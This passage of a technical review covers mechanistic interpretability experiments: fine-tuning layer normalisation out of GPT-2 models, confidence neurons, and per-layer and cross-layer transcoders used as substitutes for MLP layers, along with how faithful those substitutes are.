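1. Measure the average σ on 16 texts, with a separate average for first tokens.
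2. Fine-tune GPT-2 Small for 200 steps of about half a million tokens each, with normalisation intact.
3. Freeze the scale before the first MLP layer, train for 20 steps, freeze the next one, and continue through all twelve blocks.
4. Do the same for the queries and keys, then for the values with 30 steps between removals, and then freeze the final normalisation.
5. Remove the special treatment of document markers and first tokens, and train a little longer.

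The loss jumped after removals, in some runs to around 20, and then recovered. The run took 1,200 steps and ended with a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, compared with 3.095 for the original model.

A recoverable change can differ only slightly from an unrecoverable one. In another run, Heimersheim froze the scales inside the twelve blocks all at once at step 50, but kept the separate average for first tokens until step 200 and the final normalisation until step 300. That model recovered to 3.130.

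Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The original recipe made training blow up in the two largest models. They therefore recomputed the average σ during training, up to the moment of each removal, and added an auxiliary loss:

L_aux = λ · E[ (σ − σ̂)² ]

The average runs over all token positions, σ is the standard deviation at the final normalisation, σ̂ is its mean over ordinary tokens, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty trains the network to have nearly equal scales at every position, so it helps make the fixed-scale description true. Baroni and colleagues report that the first token's scale became close to that of the other tokens even in experiments without the penalty.

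### The fine-tuned control

Fine-tuning changes a network whether or not anyone removes anything from it. To separate the two effects, Baroni and colleagues also trained a control for each model size, with the same number of steps and the same learning rates but with normalisation intact and no auxiliary loss. They tested all the models on OpenWebText and on a filtered version of The Pile, a broader collection of text and code. These are the losses in nats:

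| Model | OpenWebText: original | Control | Without normalisation | Filtered Pile: original | Control | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Every model improves on OpenWebText after normalisation is removed, but the improvement comes from fine-tuning on that dataset, and the control improves more. Without the control, the improvement would seem to come from the removal. On the filtered Pile, omitting the control would instead exaggerate the harm from removal. GPT-2 Large gets worse by 0.081 nats relative to the original, but the control gets worse by 0.073, which leaves less than 0.01 nats to attribute to the removal. The control isn't perfect,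 because the remaining difference also includes any effect of the auxiliary loss.

The gaps are small but not trivial. Heimersheim estimated that a difference of 0.05 nats is like shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 to 93 million parameters at the same training budget. Baroni and colleagues found that the gap stayed about constant with longer fine-tuning, though they had expected it to close, and concluded that normalisation gives a small, lasting benefit. In their post, they add that the missing normalisation, the loss of certain neurons or the removal procedure itself could each contribute to the gap.

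On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 test sequences, including a court ruling and program code, caused this. Their losses began to rise at characters such as a tab or a page break, in combinations absent from the fine-tuning data, and reached hundreds of thousands or more on single tokens. On typical tokens the two models were close, with median losses of 1.09 and 1.01.

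Normalisation limits this kind of failure because the final division gives the vector a standard size, which caps the differences between token scores and therefore the loss on any one token. Replacing it with a constant removes the cap. The two networks behave almost identically on ordinary text but very differently on a few unfamiliar inputs, so a test on OpenWebText alone would have missed the difference.

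### Attribution with and without normalisation

Baroni and colleagues had hoped that the new models would be easier to analyse, and they are for one method, direct logit attribution. This method estimates how much a component contributes to a token's score (its logit) by multiplying the component's output by the final matrix, with σ held at its recorded value. Finding the true direct effect requires removing the component's output from the stream and recomputing σ. In the two-entry example, the estimate is 0 and the true effect is −0.2.

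They compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts. The average error, as a share of the average true effect, was 49% in the original model, 58% in the control and 0% in the model without normalisation. The last error must be zero because that model has no σ to recompute. The 49% is more useful for anyone studying ordinary GPT-2. It suggests that freezing σ can distort the contributions of individual heads, whereas Heimersheim had inferred from the new model's good loss that freezing it probably doesn't hide important behaviour.

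Removing normalisation did not improve a second method, attribution patching. This method approximates activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and sees how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from gradients, which is much faster but less accurate, and researchers had suspected that normalisation caused much of the inaccuracy. Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The errors were about as large without normalisation as with it, and they probably come from the other nonlinear steps, in the attention and MLP layers.

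Removing layer normalisation also changed how the networks process the first token. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm of its vector no longer grows to 3,600 and stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer. Many transformer heads direct a large share of their attention to the first token, and researchers have linked this pattern to the token's unusual norm. Yet the share of heads that give it at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%, so something other than the norm must sustain the pattern in the new network. That mechanism may already have existed in the original, or fine-tuning may have created it, as in the two-input example.

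### Confidence neurons

The clearest evidence that GPT-2 uses normalisation comes from a few neurons in its last MLP layer. They have large output weights, even though training penalises large weights, but they barely affect any token's score directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains what they do.

The final matrix in GPT-2 Small turns a vector of 768 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens. About a dozen directions of the residual stream barely affect these scores, and these neurons write almost entirely into those directions. Their output makes the vector longer, so normalisation divides everything by a larger σ and all the scores shrink together. The order of the tokens hardly changes, but the probabilities become more even. The head that wrote the 3 in the earlier example has the same effect.

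A larger σ lowers the model's confidence. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.88. If a larger σ halves both scores, that probability falls to 0.73. The first token is still more likely, but the loss is lower when the second is correct.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss twice, once with σ allowed to change and once with σ held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements agreed. For six confidence neurons, holding σ fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. This substitution test is narrower than replacing every scale, but it shows that variation in σ matters in the unmodified network. Stolfo and colleagues also found similar neurons in several model families, including LLaMA2 with 7 billion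 parameters. On repeated text, where copying can make a model's predictions very confident, these neurons lower that confidence and limit the increase in loss when the repetition ends.

Baroni and colleagues found the same neurons in the models without normalisation, with the same large weights pointing in almost the same directions, but the neurons no longer had any effect. In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing the top three at their averages lowered the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by more than 3% and changed the loss by about 0.1%. In the model without normalisation, fixing them changed neither the entropy nor the loss. The effect in the control was in between, so fine-tuning alone weakened the mechanism.

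The new GPT-2 Medium is also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The inactive neurons only partly explain this. When Baroni and colleagues switched off the top three in the control for GPT-2 Small, its entropy fell to that of the model without normalisation, but a difference in loss of about 0.06 remained, which is nearly the whole gap between the two models. Most of the increase in loss from removing normalisation must therefore have another cause. In GPT-2 XL, the neurons' effect was about a tenth as strong as in GPT-2 Small and in the opposite direction.

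### Did the original networks use it?

In July 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded from the small rise in loss that normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Their experiments support a narrower claim, that a network of GPT-2's size can predict text about as well without it. A low loss after fine-tuning can't show whether the original networks used normalisation.

Their own results suggest that the original networks did use the normalisation. The confidence neurons stopped working after the removal, and the new networks became less well calibrated. Evidence from other language models also suggests that the effect extends beyond the last layer. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), extreme values in the residual stream act through normalisation to rescale the other entries, and suppressing these values makes the models worse.

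It is harder to say how much the original models relied on normalisation. Three neurons changed the loss by only 0.1%, but average loss is a poor guide to a mechanism that matters mainly when a model is confidently wrong. The disastrous substitution result doesn't settle the matter either, since the weights may only need inputs of a standard size. Heimersheim favoured this reading in the post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, which described normalisation as something the model has learned to "deal with" but "not irreplaceable". The speed of recovery fits this view. Baroni and colleagues' runs used at most about 1% of the original amount of training data, and much of the structure they examined survived.

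Baroni and colleagues have since narrowed their conclusion. In a September 2025 workshop version, they wrote that normalisation is "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in language modeling". The 2026 conference version, now titled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits this claim to "these models", which matches what the experiments measured.

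Heimersheim did not know whether findings in the new models would transfer to the originals, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution because the internals are similar but not identical. A finding about attention to the first token or about confidence in the new models is only a hypothesis about the originals until someone repeats the experiment on them. This uncertainty matters less to a researcher who wants to understand any capable language model at all, which was Heimersheim's main aim.

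### Removing it gradually, and in other models

Later work shows that the abruptness of the change caused much of the damage. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed all the normalisation steps together but faded them out. Each step outputs a mixture,

g · (normalised vector) + (1 − g) · (vector times a fixed scale),

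and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during fine-tuning. GPT-2 Large without any normalisation reached 2.623 on OpenWebText by this route, level with the control's 2.624, so at least in that model the lasting gap seems to have come from the procedure. GPT-2 XL still fell short, at 2.531 against 2.480. On the unfiltered Pile it scored 2.65 instead of 130, which means that removing normalisation need not cause the extreme failures.

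Kanavalau and colleagues also found that the final normalisation has a separate effect during training. Once the right token has the highest score, making the final vector longer lowers the loss further, so without normalisation training keeps pushing the scores up. The final normalisation prevents this by dividing out the vector's length. When they removed it, they had to add a penalty that kept the vectors near a fixed size. They also gradually removed normalisation while training small models of up to 30 million parameters from scratch, and the loss rose by less than 2%.

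Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalisation steps from a model the size of GPT-2 Small that had a different attention function and different neurons. The loss rose by only 0.0087 nats. Somani aimed to prove properties of small circuits mathematically, and states that the proofs concern a constructed network, not the unmodified one. A related experiment in a tiny model shows why this distinction matters. Somani replaced attention heads with simple programs and fine-tuned the network around them. The network's outputs came to match the original's almost perfectly, but it had learned to bypass the programs.

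The largest network in any of these removal experiments is still GPT-2 XL. Baroni and colleagues began work on Pythia, another family of open models, but did not finish it. The open questions in their conference slides include whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and why the models without layer normalisation are overconfident. Kanavalau and colleagues say that nobody has tested their method on the extreme activations of modern large models, where a fixed scale would differ most from the real one.

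## Sparse stand-ins for a single MLP layer

Even without normalisation, GPT-2's MLP layers contain many nonlinearities. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. A concept in the residual stream can affect a later layer through any number of these neurons, and its effect depends on what else is in the stream. Transcoders replace an MLP layer with one in which only a few features are active on any token.

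### Transcoders and the first substitution tests

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, applies the form given earlier to a layer input x, with ReLU as the nonlinear function:

z = ReLU(Ux + b)

T(x) = Dz + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Row i of U is the encoder of feature i, which determines how strongly the feature responds to x. Column i of D is its decoder, the vector that the feature adds to the output. Training minimises:

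‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises activity, so a larger λ gives sparser features and a worse fit. Many later transcoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each token, a rule called TopK.

This form makes connections between layers easy to compute. If attention is held fixed, feature i adds zᵢ · (Dᵢ · Uⱼ) to the input of feature j in a later layer. The factor Dᵢ · Uⱼ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. With an SAE, the same path runs through the MLP layer's own neurons, so the connection's strength changes with the text. Shi and colleagues point out that the fixed factor is a property of the transcoder. It holds for the target network only to the extent that the transcoder matches the layer, and the method doesn't include the approximation error when it computes the connections.

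Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models by replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder and measuring the loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. At the same number of active features, the transcoders did as well as or better than SAEs trained on the layer's output. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. According to Shi and colleagues, the Gemma Scope paper, which introduced a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, found transcoders strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

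A second experiment tested GPT-2 Small's ability to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, much of which earlier work had traced to one MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the transcoder features, or only the neurons, that varied most across such prompts, and set the rest to zero. When they kept fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the ability than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, and even the complete transcoder did not fully match the original layer.

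### Variants with a better fit

A transcoder with k active features can only output combinations of k decoder vectors, plus a constant. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, relax this limit by adding a linear map S from input to output:

T(x) = Dz + Sx + c

They call this a skip transcoder and report that it reduces reconstruction error without making the features less interpretable. The sparse features no longer have to reproduce the roughly linear part of the layer. But S is dense, with about 10 million weights for one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, and interpreting the features does not explain what S does.

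Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, go further with a design called Mixture of Decoders. It keeps a dense set of hidden units h, as many as in the original layer, and uses sparse units only to rescale the output:

M(x) = (Σ aₙcₙ) ⊙ Dh

Only K of the coefficients aₙ are nonzero on any token. Each vector cₙ has one entry per output dimension, so an active unit applies its own rescaled version of the whole matrix D. If cₙ has no zero entries, that version has the same rank as D, so the output isn't confined to a few directions even when very few units are active.

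Oldfield and colleagues fitted 60 such replacements, including transcoders and skip transcoders for comparison, to layers of four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Mixture of Decoders gave the lowest loss after substitution at every sparsity level, and its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. They describe this accuracy as "some evidence" of faithfulness.

The evidence is limited because the formula can reduce to an ordinary MLP layer. If one unit is always active at strength 1, every entry of its vector is 1, and the other units contribute nothing, the output is Dh. This is a layer of the original width, which could copy the target perfectly without making anything easier to read. The trained versions were not this extreme, but they learned a shared unit that applies a common transformation to all tokens. Oldfield and colleagues also showed that the sparse units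 detect topics and steer generated text about as well as transcoder features do. This supports the labels on the units but does not explain the computation in h. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe a closely related design, which they present as preliminary.

### Replacing features with written explanations

A transcoder only helps people who can tell what its features mean. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this by substituting the explanations themselves. They began with a skip transcoder for the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token. Inserting it already raised the loss to that of an early version of Pythia, trained on only 25% of the data. They then replaced its encoder as follows:

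1. A language model writes a one-sentence explanation of each feature from texts on which the feature is active.
2. Llama 3 8B reads the explanation and a new text, and predicts on a scale from 0 to 10 how active the feature is on the last token.
3. A rescaling step gives each feature's predictions the same distribution as its true activations.
4. The 32 largest predictions go to the transcoder's decoder, and the result goes back into Pythia.

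Replacing all the features raised the loss to that of a Pythia trained on 10–15% of the data. Deleting the features' output raised it about as much. The abstract describes this baseline as setting the sparse output to zero, while the conclusion describes it as deleting the entire MLP layer. The skip connection would keep working only in the first case. The first reading fits better with the paper's remark that predicting every feature to be inactive would do only slightly worse.

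Paulo and Belrose blame explanations that are too broad. Even if the predictions correctly ruled out inactive features 99% of the time, 32,768 features would produce over 300 false positives per token, ten times the number of features that are active. The actual rate was about 80%, which means more than 6,000 false positives per token. Rescaling removes most of them but also discards many correct predictions.

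An explanation can therefore be true of every text that activates a feature but useless as a replacement, because it also fits thousands of other texts. The score also depends on the model that reads the explanation. A better reader than Llama 3 8B might get better results from the same explanations, and more accurate rescaling was enough to put the rewritten network ahead of the zero baseline.

### A feature the target does not have

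A failure like this is at least easy to notice. Olah built a toy model of the opposite problem, in which a transcoder fits well but computes its answer differently from the target. The target takes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most inputs are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned the right features, one for the positive and one for the negative side of each input. When Olah repeated one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that is active on p and outputs p. The target has no such feature, since it treats p like any other data point.

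The sparsity penalty favors the extra feature because it can handle p alone, whereas the correct solution needs three active features on p, one for each nonzero input. If the penalty is roughly λ per active feature, using the extra feature lowers the penalty by 2λ whenever p occurs, or by 2λr on average when p makes up a share r of the data. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determines whether such features form. Repetition of 5% was enough for the extra feature to form. The three ordinary features also changed so that they stayed inactive on p.

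In a simple version, the extra feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. On p the three inputs sum to 3, so each output is 1, which matches the target. If x₁ falls to 0.8, the target gives (0.8, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), because it makes each output depend on all three inputs, while each target output depends on only one.

A memorised feature can be correct, because real networks probably memorise some of their data and a faithful transcoder should then contain features for it. The toy model shows that a transcoder can also memorise data that the original network did not, but it does not show how often real transcoders do this. Olah asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

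### Matching the Jacobian

The two differ in their Jacobians, the tables of each output's slope with respect to each input. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the target's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the extra feature's has ones everywhere. Both give the same output at p, but their Jacobians differ by 1 in six entries, so the sum of squared differences is 6.

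Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds this sum to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_T‖²

Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, so the table has about 6.6 million entries per token, too many to compute routinely. Olah instead nudges the input in a random direction v and compares how the two outputs change. The average of ‖J_MLP v − J_T v‖² over random directions is proportional to the full sum. In the example, nudging x₁ alone changes the target by (1, 0, 0) and the feature by (1, 1, 1), a squared difference of 2. Averaging the squared differences over the three inputs and multiplying by three gives 6 again.

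In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorised feature, although the ordinary features used on p remained slightly distorted. Olah describes two difficulties. First, a transcoder can artificially lower the penalty by using features with very large weights and strongly negative biases. Their activations are so small that they add little to the sparsity penalty, yet they change the Jacobian a great deal. The second difficulty is superposition. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian contains one strong component for that concept and nine weak ones left over from the others. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would copy interference as well as the computation of interest.

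Any comparison on a fixed set of internal states also leaves the transcoder's behavior on other states untested. If a transcoder fits the layer at every state in the data, adding a function that is zero at all those states leaves the fit unchanged, but can change the transcoder's output in any way elsewhere. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, make the same point about activation patching and conclude that the choice of experiment determines which explanations can be told apart.

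Jacobian matching rules out some wrong functions, but not all of them. In the earlier two-input example, it would reject the false rule "output x₁", whose slopes are wrong. But it would not reject x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂)², which has the same output and slopes as the target, x₂, on all the training data, where the two inputs are equal. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, this function gives 19 instead of −1.

Training is unlikely to find exactly that function, because a transcoder's limited form and its sparsity penalty rule out many functions, and the data usually constrain the others at least weakly. In 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that patching one site at a time always revealed at least some trace of the interactions they tested. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction they had predicted showed up over ten times more strongly, in mean square, when they changed both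 sites together. The toy model shows that sparsity can favour the wrong function where the data don't determine the right one. This matters most when an experimenter steers the network or puts transcoders in its other layers, because either change can give the layer inputs it never received in training.

### Features that copy single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 published transcoders with the neurons of the layers they replace, in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each neuron in these models multiplies two values computed from the input, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, each with its own input and output direction. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above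 about 0.6 or 0.7 with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron.

Such features are a minority of the dictionary but activate far more often than the rest. In one transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9% of the features and 64% of the activations. Across models, their share of activations at this depth ranged from 38% to 83%. With the stricter threshold, their average share over the second half of each model ranged from 14% to 59%. They were usually less common in early layers.

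The neuron features also account for nearly all of the transcoder's match with the real layer's Jacobian. Following Lindsey and colleagues, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, which was about 0.3 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features combined reached about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the layer's own most active neurons, with no training, generally gave a better match than the complete transcoder. This comparison favours neurons somewhat, because a pruned layer keeps the real layer's weights. Still, a feature that captured a distinct part of the computation should improve the match, and most of the non-neuron features added little.

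They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both. With the TopK rule and 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 78% of those were neuron features. When the width was increased to a million features, only 22,000 recurred. Many of the features that did not recur had hardly moved from their random starting directions.

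The result depends on the training method, however. JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, had many more recurring features that matched no single neuron. These are the counts for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with about 262,000 features:

| Training method | Neuron features | Recurring features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| TopK, other codebase | 14,000 | 28,000 |
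| JumpReLU | 13,000 | 67,000 |

Most of the 13 published transcoders use JumpReLU, so the claim that only neuron features are stable may not hold for them. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave the extra recurring features unexplained. Recurrence doesn't prove faithfulness, because Olah's memorised feature comes from the data and the sparsity penalty and so would probably also appear in every run.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the causal role of the two groups on addition, which earlier work had traced in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. In a transcoder for that layer, they found 87 related features, 63 of them closely aligned with neurons. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 from the layer's output lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing just the 24 less aligned features had no noticeable effect, and they consider these features artefacts. But removing just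 the other 63 lowered accuracy only to 75.2%, so the 24 do seem to matter once the 63 are gone.

### Pruned neurons and the trained linear map

If neuron features account for most of the match, the neurons themselves might make a better substitute. As described earlier, Shabalin and Piotrowski's pruned neurons beat transcoders on KL divergence, but not on FVU, once a linear map (ŷ = Wy + b) had corrected their output. This pattern held across several models. Adding a skip connection and further correction terms improved FVU but not KL divergence.

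This is still a substitution test by the definition used here, because the map belongs to the simplified part and every weight outside the MLP layers is unchanged. Retraining the attention layers as well would have made it adaptation. The training loss included the KL divergence from the original model, so training optimised more directly than usual the quantity that a substitution test measures.

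However, the map changes what the test can show. In Gemma 3 4B, it adds about 6.6 million trained parameters per layer, or over 220 million in total, and in effect rewrites the output direction of every neuron. Success therefore shows that a linear map can recover what later layers need from the activations of a few dozen neurons, but not that these neurons perform the layer's function with their original output directions. Part of the correction may be trivial, since Gemma 3 normalises the output of each MLP layer, which Shabalin and Piotrowski think is why the uncorrected FVU was above one. But because the KL term measures the error of the whole network, a map could also learn to repair errors from earlier layers.

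The comparison with transcoders is also uneven because the published transcoders received no such map. A fairer test would train the same map in the same way for transcoders and, as a control, for randomly chosen neurons. Lower KL divergence also does not necessarily mean a more faithful mechanism. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Braun and colleagues in which SAEs trained only to preserve the network's output learned different features from different random starts and routed the computation differently. The Jacobian result for uncorrected neurons is better evidence, because no training could have produced it.

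### Where transcoders do better

Transcoder features detected common two-word phrases, such as "social security", much better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single feature or neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most activated that feature or neuron. The phrase appeared in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in none for neurons. In Qwen 3 4B the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%, and a transcoder trained in a more basic way scored 2.6%.

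Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score measures how much of a prediction a circuit diagram can trace through readable units instead of error terms. Gemma Scope transcoders also scored higher than pruned neurons on this measure when 10 to 100 units were active per token, but TopK transcoders did not.

Transcoders can also separate the meanings of a neuron. One neuron in Gemma 3 4B responds to both "red" and "transparent". In a TopK transcoder, two features responded only to "red". A weighted sum of four neurons approximated each feature's decoder, with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. Individual neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but harder when the sample included weaker ones.

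The phrase features may be real computations that the network spreads over many neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has many more neurons per layer, individual neurons match 20.1% of the phrases, so networks do seem to learn such units when they have enough neurons. But common phrases recur in the data, so a transcoder can use fewer active features by memorising them, whether or not the target model does. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these features. They measured faithfulness only for the Jacobian, and testing larger interventions could help to distinguish the two explanations.

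## Cross-layer transcoders in place of every MLP layer

A transcoder that replaces a single MLP layer receives the same inputs as that layer did, because everything before it is still the original network. To trace a prediction from the prompt to the output, researchers need to replace every MLP layer at once. Small errors can then build up from layer to layer, as they did in the twelve-layer chain. Ameisen and colleagues tried replacing every MLP layer in an 18-layer research model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

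### Features that write to many layers

Ordinary transcoders, trained one per layer, tend to represent the same concept repeatedly across layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" they produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks whatever an early layer wrote, so the network has to keep amplifying information that later layers use. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent such a chain with one feature at the layer where the concept first appears.

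Let x(ℓ) be the input to MLP layer ℓ and y(ℓ) its output. The CLT computes

z(ℓ) = JumpReLU( U(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) z(1) + D(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

As before, JumpReLU applies a learned threshold to each feature. The matrix D(k→ℓ) holds the vectors that the features of layer k add to the output of layer ℓ. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity loss over all layers and features:

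Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh( c · ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ · zᵢ(ℓ) )

Here dᵢ(ℓ) is all the decoder vectors of feature i joined into one vector, and λ and c are constants the experimenter chooses. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty on an active feature never exceeds λ, no matter how many layers the feature writes to.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, would take more than 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

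### Replacing all the layers at once

In the full replacement model, the CLT supplies every MLP output, while attention and normalisation run as usual. The model's most likely next token matched the target network's on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts came from a public text collection, and Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the target predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter probably lowered the agreement by removing easy tokens and may have raised it by removing the target's mistakes, so 50% is not an estimate for ordinary text. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features matched the target less often, and so did a baseline that kept only strongly active neurons.

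This is a severe test, because one large error anywhere in the network can change the answer. The top token is also a crude measure, since it counts a switch between two nearly tied tokens as a failure and ignores large changes in probability that leave the top token the same. Even so, the unaided CLT features failed to reproduce the target model's top token on half of these prompts.

Experiments on image models show more precisely where the errors build up. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, worked with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as class names. Its vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a token and adds a summary token, whose final vector represents the whole image. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the version with larger patches and 128 active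 features per token:

| MLP layers replaced | CIFAR-100, per-layer | CIFAR-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, per-layer | ImageNet-100, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| Last 2 of 12 | 61.48 | 61.20 | 80.74 | 80.58 |
| Last 5 | 61.10 | 62.08 | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| Last 9 | 56.16 | 54.84 | 76.54 | 75.36 |
| All 12 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 70.10 | 68.90 |
| All 12, summary token only | 61.40 | 61.74 | 80.46 | 80.86 |

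Late layers were easy to replace, unlike early ones. When all twelve MLP layers were replaced for all tokens, the CLT did slightly worse than the per-layer transcoders. In a few cells, accuracy was higher than the original network's, but neither higher accuracy nor lower loss makes the substitute more faithful.

In the last row, the patch tokens keep their original MLP layers, and the summary token can collect information from them through attention. The summary token may therefore need little from its own MLP layers, which would make the apparent success in that row weaker evidence. Deleting the output of those layers for the summary token alone would show how much the transcoders had to preserve.

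The losses also depend on the network and the sparsity rule. In the version of CLIP with smaller patches, using JumpReLU CLTs in all layers and for all tokens lowered the score by only 3.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on ImageNet-100. A rule that kept the 128 activations with the largest absolute values lowered the ImageNet-100 score by 13.6 points.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.1 schnell, which generates an image from noise in four steps. They replaced only the 32 MLPs in the first 16 of its 57 blocks with per-layer transcoders. On 512 prompts, the resulting latents (the compressed images that the network produces before decoding) had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures and small objects.

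### Error terms

Since the full replacement model often disagrees with the target, Ameisen and colleagues do their analysis on the version fitted to one prompt at a time, which they call the local replacement model. They build it in three steps:

1. Run the target network on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalisation scales and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Put the CLT in place of the MLP layers, and hold the attention weights and scales at their recorded values.
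3. At every layer and token, add the constant ε(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), the part of the MLP output that the CLT missed.

The sum ŷ(ℓ) + ε(ℓ) equals y(ℓ) by definition, which is why the activations and the output match the target network's exactly.

The local replacement model would match the original model with any transcoder, however bad. If the transcoder always output zero, the error terms would equal the complete MLP outputs, and the match would still be perfect even though the transcoder explained nothing. The match is therefore not evidence that the two networks share a mechanism. They can differ only once something changes, because the error terms stay fixed while the real errors would change.

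Ameisen and colleagues compare their local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away. I think this comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also has the correct slope at that point, and the local replacement model need not. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a Jacobian similarity of about 0.3 in a single-layer transcoder that would match its layer exactly if someone added its error back.

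Mazur and colleagues tested both constructions in the same network. When they froze attention and normalisation and added error terms, the cosine similarity to the original latents rose from 0.78 to between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on the denoising step, and the remaining difference was rounding error. In this second test they replaced the MLPs at only one step at a time, so the comparison isn't exact. But both tests used the same transcoders, and the higher figures are evidence only that the code works as intended.

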